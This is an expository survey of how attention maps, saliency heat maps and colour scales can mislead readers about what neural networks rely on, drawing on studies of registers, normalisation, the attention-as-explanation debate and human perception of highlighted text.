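Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that attention maps for several of these models had isolated bright spots in uniform background areas such as sky. The spots coincided with patches whose output activation vectors were about ten times as long as those of other patches. In DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, about 2% of all patches had these long vectors.

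To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a high-norm patch, compared with 41.7% from a normal one. But high-norm patches were much more useful for identifying what the whole image showed. For photographs of aircraft, a classifier named the correct type 79.1% of the time from one high-norm patch and 17.1% from one normal patch. For cars, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%.

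Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their vectors to store information about the whole image. Unlike a typical sink in a language model, these patches may well matter to the model. But a reader who sees a bright spot over the sky and concludes that the model relied on the sky is probably wrong, because the patch's vector no longer mainly describes the sky.

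To fix this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and the unusually long patch vectors disappeared. With registers, an algorithm that locates objects from a model's internal vectors did much better on DINOv2 (55.4 instead of 35.3 on one benchmark) but slightly worse on another model, OpenCLIP.

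Later work has made registers easier to add and given them other uses. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and moves those neurons' output to an extra token, without retraining the model. This works about as well as training with registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across model designs. It counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers under this rule, so the paper also has to check whether they differ from the other patches in anything besides length. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to every image and keeps them to exchange information between images, whereas earlier models often discarded them.

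A map over the image can't show attention to the registers, because they don't correspond to any part of the image. A cleaner map may therefore leave out some of the tokens the model uses.

### The same weight in short and long texts

A cell's apparent brightness depends on how many tokens share the head's attention. If a head treated n tokens equally, each would receive a weight of 1/n. A weight of 0.02 is a fifth of that equal share when there are 10 tokens, but twenty times the equal share when there are 1,000.

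The same gap in attention scores can produce very different colours, depending on the number of tokens. Suppose one token scores 3 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its exponential is about 20 times theirs, so its weight among n tokens is about 20/(20 + n − 1). That is about 0.69 for 10 tokens and 0.02 for 1,000.

Rows of the same map can also differ in brightness because they divide their weight among different numbers of cells. In most language models that generate text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The first row therefore has a single cell with a weight of 1, the second row divides the same total between two cells, and the hundredth divides it among a hundred. A head that gives equal weight to every token available to it would produce a map that is bright at the top left and fades down the page.

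Multiplying each weight by the number of available tokens puts the rows on a common scale, where 1 is the uniform share. This scale shows how selective the head is, not how much a token contributes. With 1,000 available tokens, a weight of 0.02 is twenty times the uniform share, but it still shrinks the token's value vector to a fiftieth of its length.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. The study of GPT-2 without normalisation counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that its measure of sinks tended to fall as texts got longer, especially with stricter thresholds. So a measured difference in sinks between short and long texts could come mostly from length.

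### Averaging over heads and layers

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 attention maps for every input, and researchers often average them into one. The average leaves out the norms of the value vectors, which are different in each head. Suppose one head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the transformed value vectors have a norm of 1 in the first head and 8 in the second. The average map shows 0.5 for both tokens, but if each token's two contributions point in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for the first token and 0.1 + 7.2 = 7.3 for the second.

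Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding up a token's contribution vectors from all the heads before measuring the length of the total:

‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖

This takes account of both the different norms and any cancellation between heads, and it is the measure they used in the translation test.

Averaging also hides specialised heads. If only one of 12 heads attends to a token, with a weight of 0.6, the average is 0.05. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) averaged attention over all heads to compare cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper concludes that attention didn't separate the outcomes and describes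 the weights as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of which information the model uses. One or two heads could still have behaved differently without a visible effect on the averages.

Averaging attention maps over layers adds another difficulty, because after the first layer the vector at each position already contains information from other tokens. A weight on the fifth position in layer 10 therefore isn't simply a weight on the fifth word. Information can also travel in steps. If token B attends to token A in one layer and token C attends to B in the next, A can affect C even if C gives A no weight in either layer. The cell that links C to A is then zero in the average of the two maps.

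### Drawing attention as distance

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows each attention head separately, as a scatter plot instead of a grid. Each token appears twice, once as a query and once as a key, and a query should be near the keys it matches. One plot can hold the tokens of many sentences, so it can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a map of one sentence. The plots for BERT use 200 sentences, or about 10,000 points per head.

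The difficulty is that attention depends on dot products, whereas readers see distances. The two are related by

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k

If all queries have the same norm and all keys have the same norm, a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. In real models, the norms vary, so a key with a very large norm can have a large dot product with a query and still be far from it.

Yeh and colleagues make the distance between queries and keys reflect attention more closely with two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. One adds the same vector v to every key so that the queries and keys have the same centre. This changes all the scores for a given query q by the same amount, q·v, which softmax cancels. The other multiplies every query by c and divides every key by c, which leaves their dot products unchanged. If the queries have a norm of 2 and the keys have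 a norm of 18, c = 3 gives both a norm of 6. The researchers choose c to make distance follow the dot product as closely as possible, counting nearby pairs more heavily.

Scaling mattered most for GPT-2, where the average norm of queries was 4.59 lower than that of keys. In BERT, the difference was 0.41. After the adjustments, the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product averaged −0.938 for BERT, −0.792 for GPT-2 and about −0.88 for two vision transformers. A perfect match would be −1.

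These correlations compare the 64-entry vectors themselves. The plot then reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, which distorts the distances further. One expert who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust what it showed. Nearby points can also mislead because they may come from different sentences, and a query never attends to a key from another sentence.

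Yeh and colleagues checked the patterns they saw against the attention weights for individual inputs. They found BERT heads in which each token attended mainly to the next one, and vision transformer heads that matched patches by brightness or hue. In many GPT-2 heads, most of the attention went to the first token. Their tool lets users hide that token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which reveals fainter patterns. But if the first token had a weight of 0.95, rescaling makes the other weights look 20 times as large.

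The plots don't include value vectors, so a short distance between a query and a key shows at most that the weight is large. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and say it isn't clear how to add value vectors to such a plot.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

The best-known dispute about attention maps began with models older than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, store a vector for each word, and use one attention layer to combine those vectors into a prediction. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

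They compared the attention weights with two such measures: how fast the output changed with each word (the gradient), and how much it changed when they removed the word. The agreement was weak. For film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with removal, where 1 would mean the same order. For one set of newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 for both datasets.

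Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and left the rest of the network alone. The prediction often changed little, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. In one negative film review, most of the weight was on "waste", yet shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and for many texts they found almost completely different ones. For the same review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same prediction.

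The structure of these networks probably explains much of this. Each word's stored vector can contain information about the whole text, so the vectors may be similar in the respects that matter for the prediction. If they were identical, every set of attention weights would produce the same output. The results differed where a few words settled the answer. For example, when a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes, shifting attention away from the relevant words changed the prediction.

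Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the tests with altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights separately for each text produces combinations that a trained model might never use. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

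They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. On two news datasets, its performance hardly changed (on one of them, the F1 score was 0.960 instead of 0.964, where 1 is perfect). The network didn't need attention for these tasks, so shuffling the weights couldn't show much about whether attention explains the network's predictions. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. On some of the data, the attention weights varied widely between runs, which made the altered weights found by Jain and Wallace look less exceptional.

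Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a new network to match the original's predictions on a whole dataset while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text. To test whether these alternative weights were equally informative, they gave them to a much simpler network that saw each word without its context:

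| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights gave better F1 scores than equal weights on all four datasets, and much better scores than the alternative weights on three of them. So they contain information about which words are useful for the task. That doesn't show that the original network made its prediction because of those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim it does. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer, and they warn researchers not to treat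 attention as the one faithful explanation.

Later studies have questioned the tests on both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the new network copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention weights. It adds that very different weights could be another good explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't produce different weights.

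The comparison with gradients isn't decisive either. Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients and word removal aren't the ground truth. Kobayashi and colleagues add that the gradient of αf(x) with respect to f(x) is α, so it ignores the length of f(x), as an attention weight does.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, still found no consensus on whether attention weights provide helpful explanations. But the work on norms and sinks has made one part of the dispute more concrete. Researchers can calculate how much each token contributes to a head's output instead of inferring it from the weight. To find out whether that contribution changed the model's answer, they still have to remove or replace it and run the model again.

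## How do colour scales change what a heat map seems to say?

Two very different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same heat map. Suppose one row of an attention map contains the weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and another contains 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.00. The first row divides attention almost equally among the four tokens, while the second gives half of it to one token and none to another. Plotting code often stretches each row to fill the colour scale, a step known as min-max scaling:

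(w − min) / (max − min)

The range is 0.02 in the first row and 0.50 in the second. Both rows become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a reader sees one dark cell, two medium cells and a white one in each.

| Scale | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, separately for each row | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Division by the row's largest weight | 1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.92 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Fixed, from 0 to 1 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0.00 |

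On the fixed scale, the first row is four pale cells that look almost the same, and the second runs from white to a medium shade. Dividing by the largest weight also distinguishes the rows and keeps the ratios within each one, but readers can't tell whether the darkest cell stands for 0.26 or 0.90. Min-max scaling loses the ratios as well. It gives the same result for the weights w as for aw + b, for any positive a, so it preserves only the relative sizes of the gaps between weights.

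A fixed scale can hide small weights. If 1,000 tokens share a head's attention, the average weight is 0.001. Most screens have 256 levels for each colour channel, so on a scale from 0 to 1, any weight below about 0.002 rounds to pure white. Authors therefore often have a good reason to rescale, even though rescaling makes separate maps hard to compare.

In *iScore*, Coscia and colleagues draw attention weights on a single scale from transparent to purple, with a legend, and mark weights of exactly zero in bright red. The smallest weight therefore gets the most conspicuous colour, while a weight just above zero is almost invisible. One engineer who used the tool didn't know how to tell meaningful weights from what looked like constant background noise. The exact shades mattered less to another engineer, who needed to see only where the purple stopped. He noticed that attention reached only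 nearby tokens, so he retrained the model to let every token attend to the whole summary, which raised the share of score variation the model explained from 79% to 82%.

### Separate scales for separate features

The same problem can affect the highlighted excerpts that show what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to. If the colour scale runs from zero to each feature's own peak, a token with an activation of 1 on a feature that peaks at 2 looks as dark as a token with an activation of 20 on a feature that peaks at 40. If each excerpt has its own scale, readers can't even compare excerpts for the same feature, because the strongest token in each excerpt is equally dark, whatever its activation.

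A common colour scale would fix this only if the activations were comparable. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes the vector fd, which has length f‖d‖. Doubling d and halving f leaves this vector unchanged. If the first feature's direction had a norm of 20 and the second's had a norm of 1, their peak activations of 2 and 40 would both contribute vectors of length 40. Activations equal the lengths of these vectors only if every direction has a norm of 1.

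Separate scaling can also reverse a comparison between two saliency maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) mapped images that contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog. They scaled each class's saliency scores to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one map from the other, and coloured the result from blue through grey to red. Suppose the cat scores run from 0 to 10 and the dog scores from 0 to 1. A pixel with a cat score of 2 and a dog score of 0.8 would then have scaled scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so it would appear to belong to the dog although it affects the model's output for cat more. The method can still serve its purpose of showing where each class has its highest scores.

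### Clipping extreme values

A few extreme values can hide the rest of a heat map. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the others, and that a map can be almost entirely black if the colour scale covers them. They cap values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1% of pixels the same colour.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much a map loses without clipping. In their example, each pixel in a photograph of a fireboat spraying water has a score for how much it contributed to the prediction "fireboat". When brightness scales linearly with score, reaching 255 at the largest score, a viewer sees only about the top 500 pixels, which account for 7.7% of the total score, and misses the boat itself and the water jets on the right. Across 63 images and three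 attribution methods, it took about 150,000 pixels out of a million to cover 80% of the total score.

Much of the fireboat's heat map disappears because low scores become shades too dark to see. Among the highest-scoring pixels that together make up 75% of the total score, the lowest has about 1/25 of the maximum score, so its brightness is about 10 out of 255. A standard screen emits only about 0.3% as much light at 10 as at 255, so the pixel looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the top of the scale to a fifth of the original maximum, which raises the pixel's brightness to about 50 and makes it visible. But a pixel with the maximum score now looks the same as one with a fifth of that score.

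It is less clear whether clipping helps readers. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare pairs of heat maps explaining a model's diagnoses of diabetic eye disease from 87 retinal images, with two doctors judging each image. Both maps in a pair used the same scores, but one had a linear scale, while the other clipped scores above the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the linear map about twice as often as the clipped one. The linear map more often missed important areas, but the clipped map more often highlighted areas they considered irrelevant. The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too aggressively.

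The doctors' preference doesn't show which map represented the model better, because a medically irrelevant area may still have influenced the prediction. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal image, though the notch isn't a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the notch might be typical of certain cameras and that the model might have learned to associate those cameras with disease. A developer would want to see that highlight, even though a doctor might reasonably find it unhelpful.

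### Dropping the sign

Saliency scores can be negative, and some maps show only their absolute values. The information lost depends on what the sign means. For a plain gradient, the sign shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a ball could have negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is bright on a dark background. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, a positive gradient indicated support for the class.

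If the score measures a pixel's contribution to the prediction, the sign shows whether the pixel counted for or against it. A map of absolute values removes the sign, so contributions of +3 and −3 look identical. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that dropping the signs can make maps from two very different networks look alike, but they accept hiding negative scores when these only add clutter. In the fireboat photograph, negative pixels always appeared alongside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge.

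*iScore* offers two colour scales for changes in a summary's score: a red-to-blue one and a purple one that shows only the size of each change. On the purple scale, a sentence whose removal lowered the score by 0.5 looks the same as one whose removal raised it by 0.5.

### Replacing amounts with ranks

Sundararajan and colleagues left text out of their study because designers can print a number for each word instead of drawing a picture. Many designers use colour for text anyway. Kanwal and Rizzo (2021), in *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization*, highlight the important sentences in hospital discharge notes, scoring each sentence by an attention weight from BERT. The scores within a note vary too little to produce vivid colours, so they apply a quantile transformation, which uses only the rank of each score and spreads the results along a bell curve.

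For example, five sentences might score 0.100, 0.101, 0.102, 0.103 and 0.104. If their ranks place them at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, their values on a standard bell curve are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. Stretching these to fill the colour scale gives 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 1. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40 get the same colours because their ranks are the same, although the top score is now ten times the next.

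The colours still show how the sentences rank, which may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know what to read first. But a note in which no sentence stands out looks just as varied as one with a single dominant sentence. Kanwal and Rizzo expect the highlighting to save doctors time. Their numerical evaluation compared the distribution of words in each summary with that in the original note, so it didn't test how doctors read the colours.

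### Smoothing, thresholds and overlays

Some image heat maps have far fewer scores than pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, computes its scores on a coarse grid from a late layer of the network. For ResNet-50 and a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, the grid is usually 7 by 7, so 49 scores cover 50,176 pixels. Plotting code fills in the rest by interpolation. Halfway between the centres of a cell with a score of 1 and a cell with a score of 0, it draws a value of 0.5 that Grad-CAM never computed. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, and the grid can't show which part of a cell mattered, even though interpolation gives the patch a smooth edge that looks precise.

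SmoothGrad changes the scores themselves. It makes about 50 copies of the image with random noise added, calculates a saliency map for each, and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's gradient can change sharply between images that look identical to people, so they argue that an average over similar images should be more meaningful than a single image's gradient. This is plausible, but they had no correct maps to compare theirs with and judged the results by eye. People may prefer a map that neatly highlights the object even if it doesn't describe the network more accurately.

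A threshold removes even more detail. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) rescales the SmoothGrad scores in its saliency maps from 0 to 1, then turns them into masks in which each pixel is either on or off. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 look different, while 0.51 and 1 look the same. The paper also includes the maps without a threshold, so readers can check what the masks leave out.

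Laying a heat map over a photograph mixes their colours. If both are half transparent, the brightness on the screen is the average of the two. A map value of 0.8 over an image brightness of 0.4 gives 0.6, as does a map value of 0.4 over an image brightness of 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues turn the photograph grey so that its colours don't clash with the map's, but the brightness still mixes.

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) uses the scores as a soft window over the photograph. If the window multiplies each pixel's brightness by its score, a dark pixel with brightness 0.2 and a score of 1 appears at 0.2, while a bright pixel with brightness 0.9 and a score of only 0.3 appears at 0.27 and so looks more important.

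Some saliency methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. This has a clear justification in a linear model, where a weight times its input is exactly that input's contribution to the output. But Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. The multiplication can also copy a sharp edge from the photograph into a map that had no edge there.

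### The same scores with different cut-offs

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how such choices affect what people see. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps that only partly matched an object in a photograph. A third of the participants saw the maps as heat maps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different cut-offs and picked all those that captured the object well. On average, they accepted 3.59 versions when the map spilled far beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered only a small part of it. The same scores could therefore seem to match the object at one cut-off and miss it at another.

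For heat maps, the lower cut-off mattered most. Every score below it gets the darkest colour, so raising it shrinks the region that appears important. As the true overlap between map and object improved, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heat maps and contours as for masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that viewers discounted the fainter regions, which look the same as the strongest ones in a mask.

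The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous maps, and they expected the way a map is drawn to matter little when it clearly matches or misses its object. Participants judged where the important regions were, so the experiment shows that a cut-off can change the apparent location of an explanation, but it doesn't measure errors in judging strength.

### Uneven steps in rainbow scales

Even when the numbers are plotted unchanged, a colour scale can make equal differences look unequal. The jet rainbow scale runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, explain that yellow is the brightest colour and attracts the eye most, though it is at neither the end nor the middle of the scale. Differences within the wide green band are hard to see, while small changes elsewhere can look like sharp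 boundaries. On a saliency map, a yellow region about two thirds of the way up the scale may stand out more than the dark red maximum.

Crameri and colleagues calculate that jet can distort a value by more than 7% of the displayed range, using a formula for perceived colour differences rather than tests of people reading maps. This is much smaller than the typical error of 21 percentage points that Lee and colleagues measured for single patches of luminance. But jet's distortion is systematic, so it doesn't average out over many readers. It can also make a boundary appear where the scores change smoothly.

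Liu and Heer (2018) found that people were slower and made more errors when comparing distances between colours on jet, a rainbow scale, than on single-hue scales or multi-hue scales that aren't rainbows. Readers of a heat map make a similar comparison when they judge whether one word's score is closer to a second word's score or to a third's.

Rainbow scales do better on other tasks. Reda and Szafir showed people four colour-coded maps at a time and asked which one stood out as different. People did better with scales that passed through many colours with distinct names, and the researchers found no evidence that the divisions between colours led people to infer false features. Distinct hues can also make it easier to match a patch to a colour bar. Jet is a poor choice for showing how much one region exceeds another, but it doesn't mislead people in every task.

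Hue is also unreliable for some readers. Crameri and colleagues estimate that 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, most often one that makes red and green hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues draw positive scores in green and negative scores in red, so some readers may be unable to tell which pixels supported the prediction and which counted against it.

### Dark, opaque and surrounding colours

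Readers who don't check the colour bar have to guess which end of the scale means more. Schloss and colleagues (2019) found that people generally expect darker colours to stand for larger amounts. If the colours appear to vary in opacity, people also expect the more opaque ones to stand for larger amounts. On a white page, a highlight that runs from transparent to purple fits both expectations, because it becomes darker and more opaque as the weight rises. On a black screen the expectations conflict, because the transparent end is the darkest. Schloss and colleagues found that the expectation about opacity could then cancel or outweigh the one about darkness.

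Many saliency maps, including those of Sundararajan and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, use bright colours for high scores and dark colours for low scores. Someone used to such maps may read them correctly without thinking, but a newcomer who expects dark to mean more could at first read them backwards.

Professional experience with images doesn't guarantee consistent judgements. *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation* (Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant, 2021) compared 134 neuroimaging experts, 134 geographic visualisation experts and 134 lay people. Participants saw brain scans and land-use maps in one of four colour scales, on a black or white background. They rated how well the images supported statements such as that a brain was healthy. For the brain scans, the neuroimaging experts' ratings varied most, with a score of 4.34, compared with 3.16 for the geographic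 experts and 3.00 for the lay people.

Christen and colleagues conclude that colour influenced the neuroimaging experts more than the other participants. However, the study measured how far individual ratings were from an average, and that distance would also grow if the experts disagreed about the scans for reasons unrelated to colour. The background had no significant effect on this distance. Schloss and colleagues studied a different question, which end of a scale people take to mean more, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

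Neighbouring colours also affect how bright a cell looks. The same grey appears lighter on a dark surround and darker on a light one, an effect called simultaneous contrast. Ware (1988) found that this effect was a major source of error when people read values from grey-scale maps, and that a scale with several hues reduced the error. On an attention map that runs from white to dark blue, a cell with a weight of 0.3 should look paler beside an attention sink at 0.9 than among weights close to zero. Lee and colleagues tested single marks, so the error they measured for luminance doesn't include this effect, and people may make larger errors when they read a crowded attention map.

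## How do people judge importance from highlighted words and images?

People judge a highlighted word's importance mainly by its colour, but the word's length, the words around it and the reader's own opinion of it also affect the judgement. People more readily accept an image heat map that extends beyond an object than one that covers too little of it.

### Words coloured at random

The most detailed evidence on text comes from Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from customer reviews and said that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative. The background colour of each word showed its score, from white for 0 to pure red for 1. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500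 ratings in total.

The researchers drew the scores at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a model, because real scores are often related to other properties of the words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), for instance, tested several methods of computing saliency scores on artificial sentences and found that they favoured different words and positions. If a method tended to give long words higher scores, those words would be darker on average, and people who rated them higher might simply be reading the colours correctly. With random scores, long and short words are equally dark on average, so any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the readers.

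Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the word's colour and nine other factors, while allowing for differences between participants. Colour had by far the strongest influence, and ratings rose with it over almost the whole range. So people broadly understood the display. But five other factors also shifted the ratings of words with the same colour:

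- **Word length:** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Each coloured box was as wide as its word, so longer words showed more red.
- **Sentence length:** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. The researchers suggest that a long sentence contains a wider range of shades, which makes people hold back their highest ratings.
- **Exposure:** Ratings rose as participants saw more sentences, and they were still rising after 150.
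- **Relative rank:** A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker. One participant chose 3 because the word seemed to be the third darkest.
- **Sentiment:** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than roughly neutral ones.

Participants also differed widely in how high their ratings were overall and how strongly they responded to colour. Some treated the palest shades as no colour at all, although a very low score differs only in degree from a slightly higher one.

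### Which effects appeared again

The researchers repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and 3,750 ratings. The colours were again random, but this time the model was supposedly checking facts. A third study, in English, had 60 new participants and 9,000 ratings. It used real scores from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one. Only a third of the 9,000 ratings were for ordinary coloured words, because the study also tested two other displays.

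| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exposure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

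Apart from colour, only word length had a statistically significant effect in all three studies. Effects found in only one study may depend on the language or the task, and one or two could be due to chance, since each study tested many factors. The third study was less likely to detect a small effect because it had only about 3,000 ratings of ordinary coloured words.

These results show that the effects exist, but their size is harder to judge. The statistical model places ratings on a continuous scale and estimates where one rating gives way to the next. In the three studies, each rating from 2 to 6 covered between 1.3 and 2.3 units of this scale, so the published estimates can be roughly converted into rating points. In the German study, a capital first letter added 0.4 units, or about a quarter of a point. Numerals such as "one" scored 1.4 units higher than punctuation marks of the same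 colour, and time expressions such as "today" scored 1.7 units higher. Both differences are about one point on the seven-point scale. Schuff and colleagues don't convert the effect of word length into rating points.

### Misreading the colour or doubting it

Participants were asked how important each word had been to the model, and some of these shifts may come from people who saw the colour correctly but did not believe it. One participant rated a red full stop 3, noting that the AI had coloured it red but doubting that a full stop could be important. Schuff and colleagues think participants partly replaced the question with an easier one, how important the word would be to them. That would explain why emotional words got higher ratings when the model was judging sentiment, and why numerals and dates did when it was checking facts.

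Doubting the colours was reasonable in this experiment because they were meaningless, but it is a problem when the scores are accurate. A developer might use a saliency map to check whether a model relies on something odd, such as punctuation. They would miss this if they discounted a dark full stop because it seemed unlikely to matter.

Doubt explains the effect of word length less easily. If participants believed that longer words matter more to a model, they would rate longer words higher however the scores were drawn. The third study tested this by replacing the colours with bars.

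### Bars and corrected colours

Each participant in the third study saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours. The bars appeared in a strip separate from the text and were equally wide regardless of word length. The bottom of the strip marked a score of 0 and the top a score of 1.

The corrected colours were meant to cancel the biases found in the first study. For each word, the researchers calculated

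b = p − p_ref

where p is the importance that people were predicted to see in the word, given its colour, its length, its sentence and the other factors. The second term, p_ref, is the prediction for a word with the same original score in a neutral reference context. If b was positive, people would probably overrate the word, so the method made its colour slightly weaker. If b was negative, the method made the colour stronger. It went through each sentence many times in shrinking steps, because changing one word's colour also changes the ranks of the others. In a review that read "many thanks 2scompany ...", it weakened "thanks" and strengthened the rest.

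| Factor | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes, in a different pattern |
| Relative rank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure | No | Yes | No |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | No | No | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With bars, word length no longer made any difference, which suggests that its earlier effect came from the area of colour and not from beliefs about long words. The effect of rank remained, although the researchers had expected the fixed top and bottom of the strip to give people a standard for judging each bar on its own. Participants still seemed to compare the bars with one another.

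Ratings rose with the score similarly for bars and ordinary colours, but were a third to half a point lower overall for bars. So the study shows that bars remove one bias, but not that people generally read amounts from them more accurately.

The colour correction was less successful. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the effect of exposure, and ratings did stay level from the first sentence to the last. But exposure had no significant effect with ordinary colours in the same study (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to remove. Word length still distorted the ratings, and sentence length and sentiment had significant effects only with the corrected colours. The correction also gives the same score different shades on different words, so readers could no longer look up a shade on a colour bar.

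### Highlighted neighbours

A word's rating also depends on the colours of the words beside it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, again colouring the words by random scores and telling participants that a model was checking facts. They analysed 9,489 ratings from the 64 participants who passed attention checks.

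The researchers distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. In "New York since", for example, "New" forms a phrase with "York" but "since" doesn't. They identified these phrases by combining grammar with how often the two words occur together.

A darker word on the left made people rate the next word as more important if both belonged to the same phrase. A medium-red "York" would seem more important after a dark "New" than after a pale one. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a dark "since" would make "York" seem less important. Words on the right that belonged to the same phrase had no detectable effect.

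Simultaneous contrast could explain the second pattern, because a medium shade looks paler beside a dark one. But it can't explain the first, where a dark neighbour made the word seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words one by one.

These effects were small. The F statistic, which compares the variation a factor explains with the remaining noise, was 581 for the word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any type of neighbour. Between the most extreme combinations of colours, the estimated effect of a left-hand neighbour varied by about 1 unit on the model's continuous scale for words in the same phrase and 0.6 for unrelated words. For unrelated words on the right, it varied by about 0.3. If the ratings were spaced as in the earlier studies, all of these differences are less than one rating point. Two of the three significant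 effects only just passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049.

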